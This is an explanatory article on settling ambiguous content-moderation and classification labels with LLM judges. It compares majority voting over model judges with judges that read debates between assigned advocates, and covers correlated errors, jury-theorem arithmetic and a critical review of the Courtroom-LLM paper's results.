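# Letting an LLM judge settle ambiguous classifications by reading a debate instead of counting votes

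## What does it mean for a model judge to decide from arguments instead of votes?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM judge is such a model used to read a text and, following instructions, return a label, a grade, or a choice between two texts. The same judge can return different labels for the same text, and different judges often disagree, so users need a rule for turning several answers into one. The usual rule is a majority vote. Alternatively, models can argue in writing for the competing labels, and another model reads their arguments and decides.

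LLM judges first spread as a cheap way to grade the output of other models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls them widespread in benchmark scoring, content moderation and reward modelling, which means scoring a model's outputs during its training. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term for any model that applies a rubric or policy to a text, whether a person or a model wrote it. The proposed uses they list include peer review, assessing student assignments and job applications, and annotation, which means labelling data so that researchers can count it. They also describe an Iowa school district that asked ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue to comply with a 2023 ban on library books depicting "sex acts", so that staff did not have to review each book.

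The trouble with labels is clearest in content moderation. Many platforms used Perspective API to score abusive comments, but it is being phased out, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms turning to LLMs instead. The platform writes its policy in ordinary language, and the model interprets it for each post. No written policy can anticipate every post, so the model has to decide where to draw the line in some cases.

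### Three meanings of "ambiguous"

In an invented example, a local newspaper reports that a travelling funfair has returned to the town common. It mentions that the fair belongs to a family of Irish Travellers, an ethnic minority in Britain and Ireland, and that police recorded eleven break-ins to garden sheds during last year's fair week. A reader comments, "They're back. Lock your sheds." The newspaper removes comments that demean people because of their ethnicity. The comment accuses an ethnic minority of theft if "they" means the family, but it is a neighbourly warning if "they" means the burglars.

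Calling this comment ambiguous might mean that one judge changes its label from run to run. That happens even with the model version fixed and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the same comparison in October 2026. The outcome moved between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of the prompts. Close calls changed more often, with the outcome moving on 43.4% of prompts that a separate run had scored as an exact tie and only about 5% of those where it had found a clear preference. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. An unstable label may therefore reflect a hard text or just an unstable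 judge. Rewording the instructions also changes labels, but *MCJudgeBench* (2026) rightly measures that separately, because the judge is then answering a different question.

Or it might mean that different models on a panel return different labels. Two judges can each label the funfair comment the same way on every run and still disagree with each other, and rerunning either one alone would not reveal this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency within a judge and 76% agreement between judges. Yorke's figures show the same pattern. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 scored 0.763 against its own reruns, 0.549 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.435 against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

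The last possibility is that informed people disagree about the label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is correct, as when the toxicity of a remark depends on the culture it comes from. The paper distinguishes this from two causes of similar-looking data, which are inattentive raters and raters who find both answers reasonable but have to pick one. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed cases as straightforward can hide a classifier's weaknesses.

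Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, which affects what argument can settle. A term is ambiguous in the narrow sense when it has several separate meanings, and vague when it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. The word "they" in the funfair comment is ambiguous, and someone might settle its meaning by pointing to a line in the article. The word "demeans" is vague because it is unclear how harsh a remark must be to count, and no line in the article will settle that.

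Disagreement among a panel of model judges, or among one judge's repeated answers, only weakly predicts which texts divide people. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) took 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection that preserves each human annotator's rating, and gave them to five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano, each instructed to moderate from a different perspective. The spread of the five votes correlated with human disagreement at 0.34, and the inconsistency of a single copy over ten samples correlated at 0.31. On 41 comments, at least four of the five copies agreed and gave similar reasons, yet human disagreement still averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a small group of comments, but it suggests that agreement among model judges is poor evidence that a case is easy.

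### One comment, three procedures

Suppose the newspaper runs one judge on the funfair comment five times. Three runs return "hateful" and two return "not hateful", so the comment comes down. The editor sees the label and, if the software keeps it, the 3 to 2 tally. The editor can tell from the tally that the runs disagreed, but not why. Whether fifty more runs would help depends on the mathematics of voting.

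Next the newspaper tries a panel of four different models, and they deadlock 2 to 2. With no majority to follow, the newspaper must apply a rule it set beforehand, such as leaving tied comments up or sending them to a person, regardless of what the comment says.

In the third procedure, the newspaper assigns two models to be advocates. One must argue that the comment is hateful and the other that it is not, regardless of which label each would have chosen. The advocate for "hateful" writes that "they're back" must refer to the family who run the fair, because the fair's return is the only one the article reports, and that calling Travellers thieves is an old slur. The advocate for "not hateful" writes that a warning about sheds is natural because the article mentions eleven shed break-ins, and that police blamed local teenagers.

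A separate judge now reads both speeches alongside the comment, the article and the policy. It finds the break-ins in the article but no mention of the teenagers, so it sets that claim aside. It then finds that the burglary reading explains the sheds but not "they're back", since the article doesn't report any burglar returning, and it labels the comment hateful. An editor may disagree, since the commenter might simply have expected last year's burglars to try again. But the editor can see which step decided the label and object to it, which isn't possible with a 3 to 2 vote.

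The verdict still comes from one model, and a second run of the whole debate might produce a different verdict. Adding arguments changes the information the judge uses but does not by itself make the decision repeatable.

### What a label leaves out

A vote count uses only the judges' labels and ignores the reasons they often write. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared which rules of a shared moderation policy different models cited. The rules cited by Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 correlated at 0.87 when the two models chose the same label, but at 0.48 when they chose different labels. On one post, Gemma 4 focused on an attack on Christian feeling and labelled it intolerance, while Qwen 3.5 focused on the crude language and labelled it rude. A tally would record only one vote for each label, but a judge who reads the reasons can see that the models disagree about which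 rule governs the post and can consult the policy to try to settle that.

Wawer and Chudziak describe a different kind of split. One comment in their collection read: "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The copies of the model noticed much the same features in it: a reference to a group, degrading language and a political setting. Those told to focus on harm and on community norms recommended removing the comment, while those told to focus on free expression and on the law recommended keeping it. Human annotators also disagreed strongly, at 0.82. A judge who read the copies' reasons would see that they weighed the same features differently, but would still have to decide how to weigh them.

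Written reasons can also contain almost no information. Chance and Chang gave models 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted community sometimes uses for itself, and asked whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The explanations from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two other systems scored above 0.9 for similarity in every pairing, even though the labels often differed. When the prompt included definitions of the two labels, the models repeated the wording of those definitions whichever label they chose. Without the definitions, they were more likely to mention features of the post, such as an emoji or a hashtag. A judge can check an explanation that points to an emoji or to the fourth paragraph, but not one that only restates the rule. This is why the funfair advocates were useful to the judge even when one of them made something up.

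People have long worried that a model's stated reasons may be rationalisations composed after the label. This matters much less with an advocate, because everyone knows that its instructions assigned its side. The judge, however, has to check the advocate's arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say that it must treat a critic's speeches as "claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize". The judge cannot verify some claims at all. For example, the comment "lock your sheds" is probably a joke if the person who wrote it belongs to the funfair family, but neither the comment nor the article can show whether they do.

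### Two procedures that papers call "debate"

Elasky and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that the literature calls "debate". In a judged debate, models argue and a separate judge decides from the transcript. In a group discussion, which papers often call multi-agent debate, the models see one another's answers, revise their own and then vote.

In a group discussion of the funfair comment, each of the four deadlocked models would read the other three's labels and reasons and answer again, which might turn the 2 to 2 split into 3 to 1. No model has a side to defend, and there is no separate judge. The models share their reasons, but the decision is still a count of labels, so a model that is swayed by a confident mistake adds a vote for it. In a judged debate, the advocates keep their sides to the end and can't be swayed, but the judge may believe the wrong one.

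We can therefore infer little about one arrangement from evidence about the other. If models drift into agreement when they discuss a case, that isn't evidence against having a judge read opposing speeches. Nor is the success of judged debate, which was first proposed as a way to oversee AI systems stronger than their supervisors, a reason to let a panel talk. A third arrangement is a panel whose members never talk. Kalra and Tang (2025) call this a jury in *VERDICT*, a software library for building judges, where the members score the text independently and the program averages the scores.

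Judged debates differ in how they create opposition. Elasky and colleagues have one model propose an answer and a critic model check it, and the critic may agree or disagree. Because neither model is assigned a side, neither has to argue for an answer it would reject. But if the critic agrees that the funfair comment is hateful, the judge never reads the case for leaving it up.

### The parts of a judged debate

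In the typical debate Kalra and Tang describe, the debaters receive a question, each offers an answer with supporting arguments, they respond to each other over a set number of rounds, and the judge reads the whole transcript and picks a winner. Turning this into a classifier requires six decisions.

- The shortlist of labels fixes which answers are open to argument. The funfair comment needs only two, but a policy with twenty categories needs an earlier step that finds the few plausible ones.
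- Assigned sides ensure that every label on the shortlist gets a case, including one that no model would have picked unprompted.
- Rounds let each side answer the other, so that somebody has the chance to point out that the article never mentions teenagers. Kalra and Tang give three to five as common; Elasky and colleagues used two.
- Length limits stop a side from winning by volume, since LLM judges tend to favour longer answers.
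- The order of speeches controls who can reply to whom and who gets the last word. Elasky and colleagues had both sides speak at once in each round, so that neither saw the other's speech before writing its own. The order in which the judge reads the speeches needs attention too, because a preference for whatever comes first is a known bias of LLM judges.
- The verdict rule fixes what the judge must return. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on legal cases, the judge receives the facts, the legal issue and both sides' arguments, reasons step by step, and then writes the winning party's name alone on the last line. A program can read that line and a person can read the reasoning above it.

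The verdict rule also determines whether the judge may decline to choose. Guerdan and colleagues contrast forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with a scheme that lets the rater mark every option that seems reasonable. If the newspaper's judge can write only "hateful" or "not hateful", a comment that divides informed people evenly will still get a single label after a debate, just as it would after a vote.

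## Why does majority voting fail on ambiguous cases?

The case for majority voting rests on a theorem Condorcet published in 1785 about questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that errors are independent, meaning one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

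Majority voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If three judges are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 0.7, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, and nine such judges reach about 0.90. When p is 0.4, it comes to only 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, and nine judges do worse still, at about 0.27.

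Majority voting fails on ambiguous cases when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right on them, which can happen even when the judges' average accuracy is good. Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.8 on three quarters of a test set and 0.4 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. Three judges voting get 76% right and nine get 80%, but an unlimited panel would get only 75%, because it would get every easy item right and every hard item wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this as a general tension in jury theorems. Voters share evidence and ways of thinking, so their errors are independent only once we hold those shared influences fixed. But in some of the cases we then have to consider, the influences are misleading and most voters are wrong.

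The same arithmetic applies to the funfair comment, where three of five runs returned "hateful". Suppose the judge returns that label on 60% of runs. A majority of five runs will then be "hateful" about 68% of the time, and with fifty more runs this rises above 90%. The newspaper gets a more stable label, but it is only the label this judge tends to give. If that label comes from misreading "they", the extra runs make the wrong result more likely.

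The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote, so it doesn't apply when informed people disagree because the policy is vague. If "demeans" has no sharp boundary, the newspaper can use a larger panel to learn which interpretation models favour, but there may be no correct answer for the votes to converge on.

### Deadlocks

Four judges deadlock when two are right and two are wrong. If each judge is independently right with probability p, the probability of a tie is 6p²(1 − p)², because there are six ways to choose which two are right. This is about 5% when p is 0.9, about 26% when p is 0.7 and 37.5% when p is 0.5, so ties are most common on the items where the judges are least accurate.

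Real panels tie less often. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that four-judge panels tied on 2.1% to 12.4% of items across four datasets, and five-judge panels on 1.1% or less. Easy items account for some of the difference. Judges that make the same mistakes also split less often, so a low tie rate doesn't prove that a panel is good. An odd number of judges can still tie when there are three or more labels, since five judges can split 2–2–1.

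Each of the usual tie rules brings in an assumption that the votes don't support:

- A coin toss treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. It also wastes a judge: with four judges at 0.7, a clear majority is right 65.2% of the time and the coin rescues half of the 26.5% that tie, for a total of 78.4%, exactly what three judges achieve.
- A default label, such as leaving tied comments up, assumes either that most tied comments are harmless or that a wrongful removal costs more than a wrongful approval. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, a test of small models as judges, used "Undefined" as the default, which avoids a guess but leaves the item without a usable verdict.
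- An extra judge would raise the total to 83.7%, provided it is right on 70% of the tied items too. It probably isn't. In the imagined test set, hard items are a quarter of the whole but 43% of the ties, so a fifth judge gets only 63% of the tied items right.

Some panels let one member break ties. The panel in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) gives priority to its largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the assumption that larger models are still more accurate on the items where the models disagree. Any fixed rule can also look good by chance. To measure this effect, *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) looked at the spread of scores across 300 arbitrary tie-breaking rules that contained no information about the correct answer.

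### How many votes is a panel worth?

Judges can make the same errors without seeing each other's answers, because they all read the same comment and article, and companies train their models on much of the same text. The effective number of votes is one way to express how much these shared errors weaken a majority vote.

Score each judge 1 for an error on an item and 0 otherwise, and suppose every judge's score has the same variance, v. If K judges err independently, the variance of their average score is v/K, which is why a larger panel is steadier. Now suppose the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. Each judge adds v to the variance of the total, and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs adds ρv. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

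v × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

A panel of N independent judges would have variance v/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the effective number of votes:

N = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with correlation ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent judges. As the number of judges K grows, the effective number N rises toward 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel is equivalent to more than 2.5 independent judges.

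The formula measures how much independent evidence a panel holds, not how often the majority will be right, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The ceiling of 1/ρ also assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. A theorem in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) deals with accuracy directly, modeling each judge's answer as a combination of a hidden factor common to all the judges and the judge's own noise. Adding judges averages out the noise, but when the common factor is misleading enough, most of them are wrong together. If each judge is right 70% of the time and the correlation between their underlying scores is 0.4, even an unlimited panel errs on about 20% of items.

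### Measuring shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared errors. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so for the multiple-choice questions the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

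When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. A newspaper that replaces its weaker judges with better ones may therefore get fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining ones may be less varied.

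These were mostly answers to exam questions, from models available by 2025. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges on material much closer to the ambiguous cases here. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. In the main experiment, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli chose equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement. The human majority label counted as the correct answer.

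The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth only 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error patterns at each level of human disagreement but were otherwise independent, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two further sets of 1,000 items, the real panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Comparing the panel with its best member slightly favors the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires a set of correct answers.

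All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and 36 of those were in the third of pairs where human annotators disagreed most. Some of these errors are debatable, since on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer, and on 22 of the 51 pairs no label had the support of half the annotators. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the main set were worth 5.8 votes, so people reading the same sentences made more varied mistakes.

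More recent models are no more independent. Hossain and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of answers and asked which was better. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, each model was right on 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.41 independent votes. On 300 pairs from a collection of human preferences about safety, the judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right on only 68%. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones roughly doubled its effective votes on the general benchmark, from 1.88 to 3.83. The three leading models alone still had a more accurate majority, at 93.3% against 91.5%, because independence helps little if the added judges are often wrong.

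When models make the same mistakes, the correct answer can end up in the minority, and the votes alone don't show which minorities are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

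### What voting does well

Voting takes little computation or time, because a vote can be a single word and all the judges can work at once. Laddha and colleagues found that Phi-4, a small open model, judged answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions with 89.55% accuracy when limited to about ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The best panel of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate, so a newspaper that already has a good judge may not need the other two.

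Majority voting also removes random noise. If a judge usually labels a comment correctly but occasionally slips, taking the majority of several runs will remove most of the slips. Voting can also reduce systematic mistakes if the votes are based on different material. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers identified speakers in recordings of city council meetings. All three used the same underlying model but received different inputs, including different sets of examples. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were made by that classifier alone, and the majority vote scored 87.7%, higher than any of the three.

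The margin of a vote also helps show how likely the majority is to be right. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, examines Condorcet's formula for this probability. If the two labels were equally likely beforehand and Condorcet's assumptions hold, the probability is pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ), where p is each judge's chance of being right and m is the number of votes by which the majority leads. It does not depend on the size of the panel. With judges who are each right 70% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time, but a 3–2 vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of 14 advisers with the same accuracy, whose majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split.

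Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 90.9% of the pairs where it was unanimous and 63.1% of the others, so a split vote is a good reason to look again. But unanimity is less reliable than the formula suggests. The panel was wrong on about 9% of the unanimous pairs, while nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. For agreement to be a useful signal, the judges also have to vote before they talk, because discussion can make them agree without making any of them more accurate.

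Better counting recovers only a little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli weighted the judges by their accuracy, and also estimated their error rates from their patterns of agreement. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, had more success by using information that a tally discards. They sampled Qwen3-1.7B 128 times per question, divided the answers into 16 groups, and shifted more weight away from groups with inconsistent answers to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy on a broad exam benchmark rose from 40.7% to 42.2%.

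Asking each judge to reason before it votes is not enough either. When Kohli's judges reasoned first, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. A replacement for voting has to add information that the votes lack, such as a line in the article that most of the judges overlooked, or an objection that none of them had to answer.

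## How does a judge choose between two labels argued by opposing models?

Jung and Jung (2025), in *Courtroom-LLM*, built a text classifier that adds such information through speeches from opposing advocates. One model shortlists two labels, two advocates each argue for one, and one or more judges decide after reading the speeches and some similar texts with known labels. They designed the system for ambiguous texts and compared it with a majority vote, using models from 2024.

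### From shortlist to verdict

Their worked example comes from RTE, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second ("entailment") or not ("non-entailment"). The first sentence describes security forces on high alert after an election campaign in which more than 1,000 people were killed, including seven candidates. The second is "Security forces were on high alert after a campaign marred by violence." Entailment is plainly the right label, because a campaign with that many killings was violent.

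GPT-4o reads the pair and the possible labels, then shortlists the most likely label and an alternative. Its first choice is "entailment", and since this task has only two labels, the alternative must be "non-entailment".

A program then assigns the two labels at random to a "prosecutor" and an "attorney", so that neither role always defends GPT-4o's top choice. Both advocates are copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Jung and Jung describe them as attacking the opposing label as well as defending their own. But in the prompt they print, the only task is to write one sentence explaining the assigned label. The prompt includes nothing from the other side, and there is no round of replies.

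In the transcript the judge reads, the attorney is assigned the label "entailment". It argues that both sentences describe forces on alert because of a violent campaign, and that the first adds the death toll. The prosecutor objects that "the second sentence does not necessarily imply the same level of violence" as the first. This objection gets the test backwards, because entailment requires the first sentence to imply the second, so it doesn't matter that the second is less specific. The attorney has no chance to reply, so the judge has to notice the error unaided.

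The judge also receives precedents, which are similar texts, each with its correct label and a written reason for that label. A program finds them by turning every text into a vector (a list of numbers) and measuring how closely two vectors, a and b, point in the same direction. This measure is called cosine similarity and equals a·b / (|a||b|). A value near 1 means the texts are very similar. For the example about the security forces, the "entailment" precedent is a pair of sentences about peptic ulcers. The first says that a short course of antibiotics and other medicines can cure the ulcers, and the second says that antibiotics are used against them.

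Finally, the judge receives the sentences, the full list of labels, the two speeches and the precedents, and is prompted to decide which argument is correct, "referring to precedents". GPT-4o answers, "Based on the precedents, the correct label for the sentence pair is entailment." The label is right, but the answer cites the precedents without mentioning either speech, so an editor would learn little more from it than from a vote count.

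Jung and Jung tried one, three and five judges, all copies of the same model, in two arrangements. Parallel judges read the transcript separately and vote, while sequential judges also see the conclusions of the judges before them. The arrangement changed the result for a sentence pair about the Columbine school shooting, whose correct label is "entailment". Five plain runs of the model all answered "non-entailment", and so did five parallel judges. The sequential judges answered "non-entailment" twice, then "entailment", "non-entailment" and "entailment". The system returned "entailment" although three of the five judges had chosen the other label, so it evidently uses the last judge's answer. With four judges, it would have returned the wrong label. Jung and Jung present the sequence as cumulative reasoning, but these judges passed on only their labels, not their reasoning.

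### The accuracy figures

The tests used 277 items from RTE and 500 each from BoolQ, QNLI, ANLI and Emotion. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about passages. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. ANLI has pairs of texts like those in RTE, but with three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Emotion has short posts, each labelled with one of six emotions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with zero, one and two labelled examples, in that order. In the courtroom columns, these examples are the precedents.

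| Collection | Model answering or judging | One answer | Majority vote | Parallel judges | Sequential judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | GPT-4o | 66.1 / 60.3 / 67.1 | 63.2 / 56.7 / 67.1 | 75.1 / 76.9 / 76.9 | 74.4 / 78.7 / 78.3 |
| RTE | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.8 / 72.2 / 63.2 | 72.6 / 73.3 / 64.3 | 49.1 / 59.6 / 59.6 | 53.8 / 59.6 / 61.4 |
| RTE | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 / 49.4 / 57.8 | 58.8 / 49.4 / 57.0 | 53.7 / 41.5 / 56.5 | 49.1 / 52.0 / 58.0 |
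| BoolQ | GPT-4o | 79.4 / 71.8 / 75.2 | 83.4 / 71.2 / 74.6 | 66.8 / 80.0 / 80.2 | 65.4 / 80.6 / 81.8 |
| BoolQ | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.8 / 68.4 / 70.4 | 76.6 / 68.4 / 74.2 | 51.8 / 59.0 / 51.4 | 46.4 / 57.0 / 50.0 |
| BoolQ | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 / 58.2 / 62.3 | 71.0 / 57.2 / 62.3 | 63.6 / 63.6 / 60.5 | 54.8 / 57.2 / 58.0 |
| QNLI | GPT-4o | 74.4 / 72.4 / 73.4 | 76.0 / 71.0 / 74.8 | 80.8 / 87.8 / 86.2 | 82.8 / 87.4 / 88.0 |
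| QNLI | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.8 / 70.2 / 65.6 | 75.6 / 69.4 / 67.4 | 51.4 / 58.0 / 57.6 | 50.0 / 56.8 / 53.8 |
| QNLI | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.4 / 56.8 / 51.6 | 43.4 / 56.8 / 51.6 | 51.0 / 46.6 / 56.2 | 57.4 / 49.8 / 56.0 |
| ANLI | GPT-4o | 70.4 / 58.2 / 62.6 | 76.0 / 59.4 / 68.2 | 65.6 / 66.2 / 66.8 | 68.6 / 67.6 / 69.2 |
| ANLI | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62.4 / 58.0 / 52.2 | 67.6 / 62.6 / 53.4 | 54.6 / 55.8 / 54.8 | 56.4 / 56.4 / 56.2 |
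| ANLI | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 / 37.6 / 12.2 | 44.6 / 37.6 / 33.8 | 50.4 / 50.2 / 50.6 | 50.8 / 54.0 / 54.9 |
| Emotion | GPT-4o | 19.8 / 20.4 / 25.2 | 22.4 / 17.6 / 23.6 | 53.8 / 55.0 / 56.0 | 56.2 / 57.2 / 57.4 |
| Emotion | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30.2 / 22.0 / 18.3 | 28.6 / 21.8 / 17.4 | 47.8 / 47.2 / 44.4 | 50.0 / 48.2 / 50.2 |
| Emotion | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 / 19.8 / 18.6 | 28.8 / 19.8 / 18.6 | 19.8 / 39.2 / 37.1 | 34.2 / 46.2 / 47.4 |

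Jung and Jung base their main comparison on GPT-4o with one example, where the courtroom framework wins on all five datasets. On RTE, sequential judges raise accuracy from the single model's 60.3% to 78.7%. Their figures contradict their claim that the framework beat majority voting for every model. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge and one example, accuracy falls from 72.2% to 59.6% on RTE and by more than ten points on both BoolQ and QNLI. With no examples, Gemini's sequential judges are right on 46.4% of BoolQ and 50% of QNLI, no better than chance, while Gemini answering alone gets 73.8% on both. Perhaps Gemini could not distinguish a sound explanation from a merely plausible one.

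Using one example also favors the courtroom. On four of the five collections, GPT-4o answering alone does worse with one example than with none or two. If each method uses its best number of examples, and the courtroom also uses the better of its two arrangements, the courtroom beats the vote in only seven of the fifteen rows. Even with GPT-4o as judge, it loses on BoolQ (81.8% to 83.4%) and ANLI (69.2% to 76.0%).

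### Results on the ambiguous items

Jung and Jung count an item as ambiguous if GPT-4o, the shortlister, changes its top label at least once in five runs. A text that people or other models disagree on doesn't count if GPT-4o gives it the same top label in all five runs.

Five runs detect strong instability better than mild instability. If GPT-4o gives a two-label item one label with probability q, all five runs agree with probability q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵. The test therefore flags 91% of such items at q = 0.6 but only 41% at q = 0.9, so the "normal" group includes many items on which GPT-4o's labels vary a little.

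The ambiguous groups are small. Jung and Jung show their sizes only in a chart. RTE has almost no ambiguous items, BoolQ and QNLI have more, and ANLI and Emotion have the most, at between 10% and 15% each, or roughly 50 to 75 items. On the ambiguous Emotion items, sequential judges were up to three times as accurate as a single GPT-4o answer. Jung and Jung report that this 200% gain is about 1.3 times the gain on normal items.

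The baseline is one answer from one model, not a majority vote. The items were chosen because runs disagree on them, and a vote over several runs might also help there, so the result can't show that judging arguments settles unstable cases better than counting votes. The largest gain is also on Emotion, where the single model's score is hard to believe.

### How much do the speeches contribute?

Without examples, GPT-4o answering alone labels only 19.8% of the Emotion posts correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six labels. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis (2025)* reports 80.9% for the same model on Persian texts with six emotions. Akinde, Akinde and colleagues (2026), in *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs*, trained a simple linear classifier on some 70,000 posts from a balanced version of the Emotion data, and it labelled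 91% of the held-out test posts correctly. The classifier had far more labelled data than any courtroom judge, but its score shows that the labels are largely predictable from the text.

The courtroom's score makes the baseline look even stranger. Sequential judges reached 56.2% on Emotion without precedents. If they kept to the shortlist, the correct label must have been on it at least that often. GPT-4o would then have put the correct label second on at least 36% of posts but first on only about 20%. It is more likely that the baseline was faulty, perhaps in its prompt or in how a program read the answers. The 150% improvement that Jung and Jung highlight comes from the Emotion collection.

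The baselines on the other datasets are more believable, but there too the debate isn't the only difference between the courtroom and the vote. GPT-4o draws up the shortlist of labels even when a weaker model judges, so that judge benefits from some of GPT-4o's ability on tasks with more than two labels. The precedents can also be very similar to the item being judged. In one QNLI case, the retriever found a different question about the same sentence. Jung and Jung don't state whether the single model and the vote got their examples from this retriever.

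Jung and Jung did not run the obvious control, which would keep the shortlist, the precedents and the judges but remove the two speeches. Their closest trials omit the precedents on the three collections with only two labels, where a shortlist of two rules nothing out. That leaves the speeches, the wording of the judge's prompt and the arrangement of the judges to explain any difference from majority voting. GPT-4o's sequential judges score 11.2 points higher than its majority vote on RTE and 6.8 higher on QNLI, but 18 points lower on BoolQ. So one-sentence speeches from a small model may help GPT-4o decide whether one sentence supports another, but badly mislead it about the answer to a factual question. Adding a single precedent for each label raises the judges' BoolQ score from 65.4% to 80.6%, so the courtroom's lead on BoolQ in the main comparison depends on the precedents.

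Some of the speeches hardly argue for their label. In one Emotion post, whose correct label is anger, the writer is "grumpy tired and pre menstrual" and feels as fit as "a walrus on vacation". The only advocate for anger restates the post without using the word "anger" or pointing to any sign of it. The plain vote labels the post correctly, four to one, but four of the five parallel judges get it wrong.

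### When the right label isn't on the shortlist

When there are more than two labels, a shortlist of two limits the judge's accuracy because it may leave out the correct label. If the shortlist includes the correct label with probability s, and the judge then picks it with probability j, a judge that must choose from the shortlist has an accuracy of s × j. With s = 0.85 and j = 0.9, accuracy is 76.5%, and even a perfect judge would reach only 85%. Adding judges doesn't raise this limit, because they all read the same shortlist.

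Suppose the newspaper also removes comments that accuse identifiable people of crimes. The funfair comment might break this rule even if it doesn't demean an ethnic group, because few funfair families visit a town and those accused could be identifiable. But if the shortlisting model proposes only "hateful" and "acceptable", neither debater will argue for removing the comment under this other rule. A judge that rejects "hateful" will then probably leave the comment up.

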